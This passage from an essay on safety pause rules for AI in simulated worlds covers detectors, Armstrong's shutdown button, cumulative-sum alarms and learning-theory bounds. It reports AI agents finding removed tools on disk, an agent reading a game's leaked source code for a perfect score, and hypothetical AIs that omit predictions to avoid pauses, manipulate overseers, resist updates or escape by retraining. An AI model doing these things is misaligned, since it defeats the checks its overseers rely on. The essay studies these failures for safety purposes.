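|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 1,280 | 4,490 |
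| 0.1% | 990 | 290 | 1,860 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 57 | 640 |

Even the threshold in the bottom row would create enough work to keep a small team busy. At that threshold, the weaker detector misses 9,943 of the 10,000 bad steps, and the better one misses about 9,360.

Real scores may not follow normal curves, and if the worst errors have extreme scores, the rule will catch more of them than estimated. Alrasheed and colleagues also counted the worse half of all predictions as bad, and the worst 1% might be easier to detect. But they report that detection stayed stable when they defined bad predictions more strictly, so there is reason not to expect a large improvement.

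The calculation also treats every step as separate, but a mistake usually lasts more than one step. Suppose each mistake lasts ten steps, so the 10,000 bad steps are 1,000 mistakes. If the detector has an independent 13% chance of flagging each bad step, it will catch about 75% of the mistakes, still with 9,900 false pauses.

Averaging the scores over blocks of ten steps can catch more mistakes, depending on how correlated the scores are. If the random variation in the scores is independent from step to step, and each mistake fills one block, the rule catches 92% of the mistakes with only about 990 false pauses. It catches about 24% if scores within a block have a correlation of 0.5, and 13% if they are identical, the same as without averaging. Scores from neighbouring steps are probably strongly correlated, since each frame is almost the same as the last.

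A mistake can also persist after the detector stops flagging it. Once the video wrongly shows the fruit in the gripper, lifting it looks normal. A detector that compares each state only with the one before, as MEND does, therefore has its best chance of catching the error at the moment of the false grasp. Mei and colleagues note a similar problem with confidence maps, which may stop marking a patch as doubtful if the model uses only a few past frames. Operators could reduce the problem by treating anything the AI does with a doubtful fruit as doubtful too.

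### What a detector has to assume

Better engineering will raise these numbers, but there is a limit to what a detector can learn from familiar data alone. Researchers study this limit in work on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from a different source than the training data.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can succeed in every situation where familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Some impossibility results hold even without overlap. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a universal detector, and that different situations need different detectors.

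Suppose a simulator has data on a reaction at 20, 21 and 22 °C, and the AI wants to try 21.5. The data fit a world in which nothing unusual happens at 21.5, but they also fit one in which something strange happens at exactly that temperature. More measurements would shrink the gaps between data points but not eliminate them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed which extra assumptions help.

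Suppose we also assume that unfamiliar conditions are always more than one degree away from familiar ones. Then 21.5 must be familiar, because it is within a degree of the data, and a rule can accept it and flag 30. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector works this way. It accepts a case only if the case is familiar in every world that fits both the data and the assumption. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms become rarer as data accumulate. They proved that detection is also possible if the two kinds of cases don't overlap and the probability of familiar or unfamiliar cases varies smoothly.

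If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Using the assumption can also take an enormous amount of data. Ten evenly spaced measurements cover a range of temperatures, but covering ten variables at the same spacing takes ten billion measurements. A video frame has thousands of variables, and images of a fruit in the gripper and a fruit beside it may differ by only a few pixels.

The usual methods make assumptions too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most of them measure something related to unfamiliarity and treat it as unfamiliarity itself. The researchers trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard method based on the classifier's internal features scored only 0.537, because the classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. The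 redrawn maze is the same kind of failure, since the encoder turns something new into something familiar before any detector receives it.

The classifier's uncertainty didn't reliably distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In tests with 14 models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The classifier could also be uncertain about familiar images, for example when they contained several objects.

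Li and colleagues also criticise model uncertainty, which most of the methods in earlier sections try to measure. As familiar data accumulate, the models that fit the data agree more, even about things the data don't include. In one experiment, more training data made model uncertainty worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This criticism is strongest for classifiers, which can ignore most of an image. A simulator has to predict the whole scene, and a pause rule only has to detect wrong predictions. There is no reason to pause when the simulator predicts an unfamiliar state correctly. But the stretched diamonds show that models can also agree on a wrong prediction.

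A model that estimates how probable each frame is may not be a better detector, because it can assign a high probability to an unfamiliar frame. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that would suspect a different coin because typical sequences have about 600 heads. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this problem in models that generate images and cites evidence that the probabilities they assign depend mostly on fine visual details that very different scenes share.

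The remaining option is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. *AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a detector that can learn from such examples, acknowledges that the choice of examples determines where the boundary falls. It adds that good results on particular test sets may not show a general ability, because most possible unfamiliar inputs remain untested.

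Tests of detectors for acting systems have the same limitation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considered 54 combinations of environment and fault, and based its main results on 24 of them. All the faults began abruptly. A detector could do well on these and still miss a simulator that gradually becomes inaccurate.

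Each detector for video worlds relies on an assumption about the model's errors. Hansen and Wang's signals depend on the model behaving erratically where it has little training data. Confidence maps and the HaWMPO score depend on future mistakes resembling those in the recordings. Alrasheed and colleagues say that MEND assumes a hallucinated state lies outside the range of normal states, which may fail for a predictor whose errors look normal.

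An AI's search is a harder test of these assumptions than a set of recorded actions. HaWMPO comes closest to running that test. Its robot learns inside the video world while a fixed detector adjusts the robot's reward, and the robot's real-world performance did improve. But training lasted only 200 steps, on short tasks such as putting a tissue in a box. A more capable AI that searched for months could find many more false successes that the detector scores as real.

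## AIs that stop when their own predictions fail

An AI can also predict what it will observe next and end the run if the observation differs. Unlike the hallucination detectors for video worlds, this method responds to an actual error. However, as REINVENT4 illustrated, if the AI observes only a simulation, its predictions won't fail just because the simulation is wrong about reality.

### Armstrong's shutdown button

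In 2016, a year after describing the simulated room, Armstrong proposed an AI that shuts itself down. The design relies on the fact that a model of the real world is always incomplete, while a model of a computer program can be exactly right. The AI knows all the rules of its virtual world, including the ones that govern the AI itself, and considers two hypotheses:

- H1: its model of the virtual world is entirely correct.
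- H2: bits in the virtual world sometimes flip at random.

A program that runs as written never flips its own bits, so for the operators, H2 represents outside interference, such as faulty hardware or a person changing the program. The AI can notice this interference without a theory of what lies outside. Armstrong also wants the AI to count surprises about itself as evidence for H2, such as new abilities that its model can't explain.

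The AI has a button that stops the virtual world, the AI included, and sends a signal to the operators. Its payoff depends on when it presses the button:

payoff = r^T × u if H1 is true

payoff = r^T × 2 if H2 is true

Here u measures how well the AI has done its task, from 0 to 1, and T is the step at which it presses the button. The discount factor r is slightly below 1, so the payoff shrinks with every step. Under H1, the AI does best by finishing the task well and then pressing the button. Under H2, its work doesn't affect the payoff and waiting reduces it, so the AI should press at once. The 2 is there to make stopping under H2 worth more than any success under H1.

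Suppose the AI can press the button now, with u = 0, or finish its task and press it after 10 steps, with u = 0.9. If p is its probability for H2, pressing now is worth 2p on average. Waiting is worth

r^10 × (0.9 × (1 − p) + 2p)

With r at 0.99, the AI stops now only if p is above about 81%. With r at 0.9, waiting ten steps reduces the payoff by almost two-thirds, and the threshold falls to about 19%. If the AI initially assigns interference a probability of 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to favour H2 by about 4,250 to 1 before it stops when r is 0.99, and by about 240 to 1 when r is 0.9.

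A lower r also makes the AI more likely to choose a quick, poor result over a slower, better one. Suppose it is certain of H1 and could settle for u = 0.5 after two steps. With r at 0.99, it does the full job, which is worth 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the quick result. With r at 0.9, it settles for the quick result, which is worth 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the full job. This is one of the unfortunate trade-offs that Armstrong warned the formula might involve.

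A smaller problem is that the signal is ambiguous. The AI collects nothing under H1 until it presses the button, so it presses the button both when it has finished its work and when it suspects interference. People would have to look inside the run to find out why it pressed the button.

### Two thresholds instead of one

In a follow-up post, *AIs in virtual worlds*, Armstrong pays the AI a reward every turn and a separate reward R′ for shutting down, which it gets only if H2 is true. A discount factor γ again reduces later rewards. Armstrong proved that suitable rewards exist for any pair of probabilities p and q, with q the lower one, that satisfies

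((1 − p) / p) ÷ ((1 − q) / q) < 1 − γ

The AI then always shuts down when its probability for H2 is above p, and never shuts down when that probability is below q. Between q and p, it may do either.

For example, let γ be 0.9, let the reward for each turn be between 0.9 and 1, and let R′ be 17. An AI that is 95% sure of interference expects 16.15 from shutting down now. Waiting a turn is worth at most 15.99, even if the AI learns the truth in that turn, so it shuts down. At 50%, shutting down is worth 8.5 and carrying on forever is worth at least 9, so it carries on. The reward for each turn has to be nearly the same whether the AI does well or badly, because otherwise an AI that was doing badly would give up little reward by shutting down.

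A more patient AI (one with a higher γ) still needs a wider gap between the two thresholds. If operators don't want the AI to stop below 50%, the upper threshold has to be above 91% when γ is 0.9, and above 99% when γ is 0.99. Armstrong shows that the thresholds can be closer together if the AI's probability has to stay beyond one of them for several turns before the guarantee applies. With ten turns and a γ of 0.9, the upper threshold falls from 91% to about 61%, but the AI may then take ten turns to react.

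The AI also needs a good version of H2. Armstrong points out in *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds* that interference will probably not be uniform. The hardware behind one corner of the virtual world might flip bits while the rest runs perfectly. A version of H2 that gives each bit its own flip rate fits this pattern better than one with a single rate for all bits, and Armstrong expects it to help the AI catch the fault sooner. This should hold eventually, but the version with separate rates also spreads its probability over more possibilities and may need more data at first, though one unmistakable flip is enough to confirm H2 under either version.

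Armstrong would forbid any version of H2 in which the AI's own actions provoke changes from outside, even when it is true. For example, a heavy calculation by the AI might strain the hardware and cause flips. But an AI that can suspect such a link might start to test the outsiders, for instance by putting something tempting in the virtual world to see whether anybody reacts.

This restriction makes it awkward to pause the simulation, run an experiment and resume. When operators enter a laboratory result, they change the world from outside in response to something the AI did. The AI isn't allowed to consider that explanation, so it would treat the change as random interference and press the button. To continue, operators would need a new copy of the AI whose model already contained the result.

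### What the button cannot detect

The trigger responds only to interference with the program. For example, when drugs A and B are both in the simulated room, the program computes less than a fifth of the true level of A. An AI that knows the program's rules predicts the same wrong level. No bit has flipped, so H2 becomes no more likely and the AI doesn't press the button. The same would be true if an undisturbed simulation were wrong about every drug in it.

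Armstrong leaves this problem to people, who look at the AI's solutions after the run. If the AI lists 1,000 molecules that should bind to a protein, chemists can test them and either find one that works or learn that the model of binding is bad. Some solutions will exploit a flaw in the model and others will be brilliant, and people have to work out which is which. Armstrong calls this testing models to destruction.

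This approach is riskier when the AI produces a complete treatment than when it produces a list of molecules. In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI told to cure the flu designs a virus that makes people almost immune to it but kills them all a few years later. The reviewers see how the immunity works and approve the virus. Armstrong suggests defining death in the model and checking whether the cure relies on it. That helps if the simulator can predict the later deaths, but not if they depend on biology the simulator leaves out.

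The design also makes the demanding assumption that the AI has an exact model of its world. An AI that has to learn how its world works will make wrong predictions all the time, as the chess beginner does, and each of them could look like a flipped bit. The design therefore suits a planner that receives the rules in advance much better than a learner.

Armstrong considered and rejected a version that would know about outside influence but ignore it. The AI would look for the best action that "machine A" could compute, knowing that it is machine A. It would not try to modify itself, because it might then no longer be machine A. Armstrong saw that the same reasoning gives it a motive to stop anyone else from modifying it. It would then have a preference about the real world, and might set up a separate subsystem to manipulate people. Such an AI could resist operators who tried to update it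 during a pause.

Dropping the trigger has a different drawback. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, Armstrong confines an AI until a fixed time, gives it goals that end at that time and, like Hibbard, forbids anyone to look until the run is over. If there is even a small chance that the AI cares about later events, it may slip a manipulative trick into its output whenever it loses nothing by doing so. Armstrong considers the version with the button safer to observe.

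### Adding up prediction errors

A robot in the real world can use prediction errors more directly, because its observations come from reality. In the forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, a commenter first suggested shutting a robot down whenever a network trained on familiar scenes can't compress what the robot sees. Suppose a factory robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. The network can't compress the daylight and open sky well, so a simpler controller stops the robot.

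Another participant objected that something new may look familiar. If the factory installs a machine with its own AI, the robot's observations of that machine might compress as well as those of ordinary factory equipment, even though the robot has never dealt with another AI.

The commenter then added a second check. The robot predicts its next few frames, with probabilities for random outcomes, such as a tossed coin landing on heads, tails or its edge. A separate program compares the predictions with the sensor readings and adds up the differences. If the total reaches some multiple of what it was in simulation, the program shuts the robot down. This could catch the new machine if it moves in ways the robot mispredicts. The commenter was not sure how to add up the errors robustly.

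A plain total won't do. Every prediction is slightly off, so the total grows forever and eventually crosses any threshold. Statisticians have a standard solution, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It subtracts an allowance k from each error e before adding it, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold h. Suppose a robot's errors average about 1 in simulation, and its operators choose k = 1.5 and h = 3. The run below has a single glitch at frame 4 and a lasting failure from frame 7:

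| Frame | Error | Error minus 1.5 | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +0.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | +0.9 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 2.1 | +0.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | +1.0 | 3.7, alarm |

A rule that stopped at any single error above 2.6 would have stopped for the glitch and missed the failure. With the cumulative sum, the glitch's effect fades without triggering a stop, and the failure is detected at its fourth frame.

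The commenter also suggested adding the badly predicted frames to the robot's training data after a stop. People would have to approve each update. Otherwise, the commenter noted, a robot could walk out of the factory, freeze, train itself on the outdoors, unfreeze, and continue its escape in stages. A simulated world that resumed automatically after every pause could have the same problem, since each pause would make the next stretch of unknown territory look familiar.

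### How well the cumulative sum works

In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) ran the test on programs that predict how nearby cars will move. They altered the recorded paths of cars in ways that people would hardly notice but that made the predictions much worse. For one program, the average error rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres. In an example run, they introduced the change at step 490 and the test detected it at step 504.

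They used a form of the test that weighs each error by how much it favours failure over normal operation:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + log(g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)))

f gives the probability of each error when all is well, and g its probability after the failure. The sum tends to fall before the failure and rise after it. In the example the threshold was 7, so the sum climbed by about 0.5 per step.

If the errors are independent and f and g are right, a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least e^b steps between false alarms, which is about 1,100 for a threshold of 7. Doubling the threshold to 14 roughly doubles the delay, to about 28 steps, but raises the guaranteed average to 1.2 million steps. This is a far better trade-off than single-step thresholds gave for video worlds. Consecutive errors are seldom independent, though, and real runs will fall short of these averages.

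Knowing what a failure looks like makes detection faster. Guo and colleagues tuned several methods to the same false alarm rate and measured their average detection delay. The delay was 3 steps when the test used the full distributions f and g, 8 when it used only their averages and variances, and 15 and 50 for two simpler statistical tests.

When nobody knows g, the operators have to guess how much the errors will rise, and a guess that is too high can make the test miss the rise. In one comparison, the errors rose by 2.5. A test built for a rise of 1 caught this, but tests built for rises of 5 and 10 did not. For errors that follow a normal curve, for example, the allowance above the usual average is half the assumed rise, so a test built for a rise of 5 subtracts 2.5 each time, which cancels the whole rise. Operators should therefore build the test for the smallest failure they care about.

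The same sum can accumulate warnings instead of prediction errors. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, trained a network to estimate, from a robot's camera, the chance that a person would soon judge its path unsafe. They tried five ways of turning the scores into alarms on 142 hazards, with each method set to allow ten false alarms an hour:

| Rule applied to the same scores | Hazards detected, out of 142 |
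|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 85 |
| Single-frame threshold | 53 |
| Moving average that favours recent frames | 37 |
| Sum over the last 8 frames | 26 |
| Test based on a betting score | 16 |

Using a plain sum of recent scores did only half as well as not summing, probably because the plain sum also adds up ordinary noise. The cumulative sum ignores most of that noise, since about 97% of frames in normal driving were below its allowance. So the commenter was right to worry about how to add up the errors.

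### Kepler

Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, describes an agent that stops in the middle of a plan when a prediction fails. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without rules or a stated goal. A language model plays each game for a while and writes a program that predicts what every action does. The agent then works as follows:

1. It runs the program on all the moves recorded so far and compares the results with what happened.
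2. It searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that should complete the level.
3. Before each move in the real game, it predicts the next screen.
4. If the real screen differs, it cancels the remaining moves and gives the language model the counterexample, so that it can correct the program.

Kepler scored 100, the maximum, on all 25 public games when it used Claude Opus 5 as its language model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95.97. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few moves it needs compared with people. On 181 of 183 levels, the final attempt with Opus used no more moves than the median person. But the agent had already learned the games and refined its play before these attempts. The scored levels took 7,292 moves, while the logs contain at least 13,688.

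Wu doesn't know how much of this success is due to Kepler's tools. Wu took the tools away from six control agents to find out, but all six found them elsewhere on the disk and used them. Wu counts four systems that share the design of interrupting a plan when a prediction fails, but doesn't regard this as evidence that the design makes agents more reliable.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. In every setting of its main study, agents that had to check their programs against recorded moves ranked first, sometimes narrowly. However, a newer language model completed every public level without that requirement, using 41% fewer moves than people. The agents that did the checking also had a tool for stopping a plan when the outcome didn't match the prediction, but no instruction mentioned it. The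 agent in an earlier system, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), was instructed to use such a tool but could bypass it, so these results don't isolate the effect of stopping.

Kepler's main gap is that it doesn't stop when a prediction is missing. It may leave parts of the screen blank in its predictions, and nothing checks those parts. If the prediction program crashes, the move goes ahead with a warning. If the program predicts nothing, the move goes ahead and the log labels it "UNVERIFIED". Wu acknowledges that a mistaken plan can continue this way.

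A pause rule for a dangerous AI would have to treat a missing prediction as a failed one, because an agent can look accurate by predicting only what is easy. In one game, the predictions of the agent in *Tycho* (2026) covered 98% of the screen and were all correct, but they left out the row that shows how many moves remain, which could matter a great deal to a plan. Some blanks are legitimate, since part of the screen is decoration, but an AI that wants to avoid pauses has a reason to leave out important things too. People should therefore decide what it must predict, which in a simulated hospital might be the patient's pulse and blood pressure.

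An outside predictor would reduce that incentive. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, which checks a robot's planned actions against a separate world model. That model stays frozen during the check, so the robot can't change it to make its own record look better.

Even complete predictions can hide a missing rule. On the last level of one game, the agent's program matched 4,655 of 4,670 recorded moves. The agent reported searching about 410 million arrangements without finding a solution. It lacked a rule about how something in the game is deflected, which was visible in the animation between turns, and the agent had been predicting only the screen after the animation ended. Once Wu kept the animation frames, the agent found the rule and needed 57 moves for the level. (Wu notes that the number of frames had also contained clues, so the pictures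 may not have been essential.)

In another run, an agent found the source code of the game it was playing, read all 2,172 lines and got a perfect score. When Wu repeated the run without the leak, the score was 46.91. The log of the first run contained no wrong predictions. A trigger based on surprise won't stop an AI that predicts correctly because it has looked up the answers.

### Warning before a step and surprise after it

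FLARE stops before moving the atoms when its force field's estimated uncertainty is too high, while Kepler stops after a move when the game's outcome differs from its prediction. FLARE's check works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and the stretched diamonds showed that a whole ensemble can be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is low. Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't require that estimate, so even if all the models had agreed on the wrong energy, measuring it would have exposed the error.

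Stopping late does Kepler little harm, since a wrong prediction usually wastes only a move. Some agents for the same games don't stop when a prediction fails. The one in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) can send up to 100 moves at once, and a wrong prediction about the state of the game doesn't interrupt the sequence.

A physical robot has less room for error. Kang and Seo's robot processes two frames a second, so it would take two seconds to process the four bad frames in the earlier table. That is soon enough to stop a slow robot from wandering across a car park, but too late if the robot is one second from a ditch. For this reason, their alarm looks ahead, and 64 of the 142 hazards triggered it more than two seconds before a person took over. Another 57 triggered no alarm in time, probably including some of a kind that was rare in its training data.

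Inside a simulation, operators can undo a surprising step by going back to a saved state, so surprise rarely comes too late to prevent harm there. But the most important surprise, finding that the simulator is wrong about reality, doesn't happen inside the simulation. With drugs A and B, the first observation that could contradict the simulator is a real measurement. If that measurement comes from a test tube, the mistake does little harm, but if it comes from a patient's blood, the patient has already taken the drugs. With Armstrong's flu virus, the first contradicting observation would come years after everyone had been infected.

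Experiments during a pause carry the same danger, because a chemist might discover that the simulator was wrong only when the mixture explodes. Operators need a warning rule to decide which steps to test, and they need to keep each test small enough that a surprise does little harm, for example by mixing a milligram before a kilogram.

Chemists could randomly check for missed failures and add the errors they find to a cumulative sum. This would reveal a simulator that is confidently and persistently wrong, which no warning rule is guaranteed to do, but it would be slow. If chemists tested one step in every 1,000 and the sum needed 14 results to reach its threshold, as in the driving example, the AI would take about 14,000 steps in a faulty world before the alarm. Operators would then have to discard or recheck everything the AI had built on those steps.

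## How often a cautious learner must ask for help

Every pause takes up somebody's time, so a pause rule is practical only if pauses become rare. Learning theorists have studied how often a program must ask for help when it can ask a person instead of guessing. This depends on what the program can assume about its world and whether it is allowed any mistakes.

### Answering accurately or admitting ignorance

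*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must, for each input, either give an answer within ε of the truth or output "I don't know" and then observe the answer. One inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The theory measures a learner by how many times it might output "I don't know". The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so it also holds when an AI steers a simulation towards strange states.

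In one of their examples, the owner of a bar wants to predict fights. One customer, the instigator, causes a fight whenever they are present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With three customers, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps a list of the pairs that fit everything so far, and makes a prediction only if every pair on the list gives the same one. Suppose that Cy is the instigator and Ann is the peacemaker:

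| Night | Customers present | Pairs still possible | Prediction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 6 | Don't know | No fight |
| 2 | Ann and Bob | 4 | Don't know | No fight |
| 3 | Bob and Cy | 3 | Don't know | Fight |
| 4 | Ann and Cy | 2 | No fight | No fight |
| 5 | Cy | 2 | Don't know | Fight |

The learner asks for help on four of the first five nights. On the fourth night it can answer without knowing who the instigator is, because both remaining pairs give the same prediction. After the fifth night only the right pair is left, so the learner never has to ask again.

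Each admission removes at least one pair, so there can be at most five admissions. With ten customers there are 90 pairs and at most 89 admissions, while a learner that memorised the result for each group might need 1,024.

Ensemble disagreement works in a similar way, with a handful of trained models in place of the full list, and it has the same weakness. The accuracy guarantee holds only if the truth is on the list, and Li and colleagues left the case where it isn't as an open problem. If the bar has two instigators, the list can shrink to one wrong pair, and the learner will then make wrong predictions without asking.

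Randomness makes the questions more expensive. If a reaction gives one of two products at random, the number of experiments that guarantees an estimate of the probability within ε is

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2 / δ)

An estimate within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 experiments, and one within a single percentage point takes about 18,400.

### What it costs never to be wrong

Suppose exactly one of the 499,500 pairs of substances in the simulated room is deadly. A learner that may never be wrong can't call an untested pair safe until it has found the deadly one, so it may have to ask 499,499 times. A learner allowed one mistake doesn't need to ask, because it can call every pair safe until it is wrong, and then it knows which pair is deadly. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use a problem of this kind in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show how much allowing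 a single mistake can reduce the number of questions.

They also proved that, with a list of N possibilities and two possible answers, permitting one mistake reduces the maximum number of questions from N − 1 to about √(2N). For a million possibilities, the maximum falls from 999,999 to about 1,400, and with two permitted mistakes, 300 questions are enough. With one permitted mistake, the learner asks only when a sizeable minority of the possibilities disagrees with the rest, and otherwise goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, only a small minority remains, so the learner can ask about every disagreement from then on without exceeding the maximum.

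Operators could accept this trade-off for errors inside the simulation, where they can restore a saved state, but not for the deadly pair if the mistake would lead a chemist to mix the two.

### Why a product is unforgiving

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, modelled mistakes that nobody can undo. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ for the round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in it, given that none has happened yet. The learner's aim is to maximise

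μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. It never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

A payoff of 0.999 in each round leaves a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds and about a 0.005% chance over 10,000. To have a 99% chance over 1,000 rounds, the learner needs a payoff of about 0.99999 in each.

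Most learning theory is about averages, which hide this problem. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is wrong only 0.1% of the time, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 23,000.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a study of learners that run without resets, uses the same product and points out that periodic resets limit how far the risk can build up. A simulated world can be reset at any time, so a simulated explosion doesn't count as a catastrophe. The product should include only the rounds that affect the real world, such as the experiments done during pauses and any treatment that people take out of the simulation and use. With 1,000 experiments that are each 99.9% safe, the chance of avoiding an accident is still only 37%.

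### Why a few questions are not enough

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In other words, in some worlds the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the learner is almost certain to cause it.

The proof builds such a world. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The wrong action does no harm at the edges of a section and the most harm in the middle, where it lowers the payoff by L/(2f). L limits how quickly payoffs can change from one situation to the next. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, an answer about one section reveals nothing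 about its neighbours, so the learner can only guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

The proof uses more sections than the learner has questions, but fewer than there are rounds. If there were too few sections, the learner could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as rounds, mistakes would do so little harm that, with L = 1, even a learner that is always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a long run.

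For example, with a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections get no question, and the learner chooses wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%, but together they leave the learner about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Real chemistry is far more regular than this world, so a pause rule might still work there. But the theorem shows that no rule can be safe in every possible world and also pause rarely.

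### When questions can become rare

The outlook is better if the learner knows a simple enough set of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. The Littlestone dimension is a stricter measure, suited to cases where an adversary picks the situations one at a time. Plaut and colleagues require one of the two to be finite. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations also mustn't be too concentrated in any small region.

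Their learner gives each policy a weight, which falls when the policy disagrees with the mentor, and uses the weights to pick a policy for each round. It asks for help in two cases:

- at random, with a fixed probability, to update the weights;
- whenever the situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the action that the policy now proposes.

The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With 100 mistakes, L = 1 and a distance limit of 0.0001, the regret is at most 1%.

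As T grows, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question approach zero. A longer run can be safer because the learner knows T in advance and uses a stricter distance limit when T is larger, so it asks more questions in total.

Plaut and colleagues give explicit numbers for a simpler case, in which a situation is a single number, such as a dose. Suppose that doses run from 0 to 1, L is 1, and the mentor's advice divides the range into at most ten stretches, with the same action throughout each. For any chosen number g, a variant of the learner asks at most 5g questions and has a regret of at most 20T/g²:

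| Rounds | g | Most questions it can ask | Share of rounds | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 million | 400,000 | 2 million | 2% | 1.25% |

These are upper limits, and a real run might need fewer questions, but 100,000 questions about one dose would be a lot for anyone to answer.

### Mistakes that change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same series of situations, so if the learner wrecks the laboratory, it is compared with what the mentor would do in the wreckage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this flaw by letting the mentor start from the same place and follow its own path, then comparing the total reward each collects.

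They proved that the average gap in reward and the share of steps with a question can both approach zero even when some errors are irreversible. The proof has three stages. The first takes an ordinary learner that sees every correct answer and shows that a modified version can still do well when it sees only the answers it asks for. The second adds the distance check, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows that a learner that can avoid catastrophe for every payoff function allowed by the assumptions will also tend to stay in the kinds of states the mentor would reach, and will therefore get nearly as much reward as the mentor.

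The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of variables needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)):

| Variables | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 100 variables, the guarantee allows the learner to ask for help almost all the time because, as with the evenly spaced measurements of ten variables, it needs examples throughout a space that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A simulated patient would have many more than 100. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions, but they also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

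### What the guarantees assume

The assumption about similarity does most of the work. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, it requires that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

So advice for one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should carry about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance must treat the two spots as very different.

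Chemistry has many such jumps. Methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, but an amount of methanol that would blind someone may be harmless if it is ethanol instead. Plaut and colleagues proved that, without the assumption, the learner can again be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it rarely asks for help, even when the mentor's policy is as simple as "take this action only inside one interval".

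The other assumptions are also difficult to meet in a paused simulation:

| What the theorems assume | Difficulty for a pause rule |
|---|---|
| The mentor answers every question | The answer may be unknown, even to experts |
| The mentor's policy never changes | People learn, get tired and disagree with one another |
| The learner knows a simple set of policies that includes the mentor's | Nobody has written down such a set for expert judgement about new chemistry |
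| If only the VC dimension is finite, situations are spread out | An AI may return again and again to one promising corner |
| The learner can measure distances perfectly | This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states |
| In the 2025 model, the learner sees the whole state | The simulator may leave out something important, such as humidity |

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the learner's safety is only guaranteed to be close to the mentor's. If the mentor would approve a virus that kills everyone years later, the learner may approve it too.

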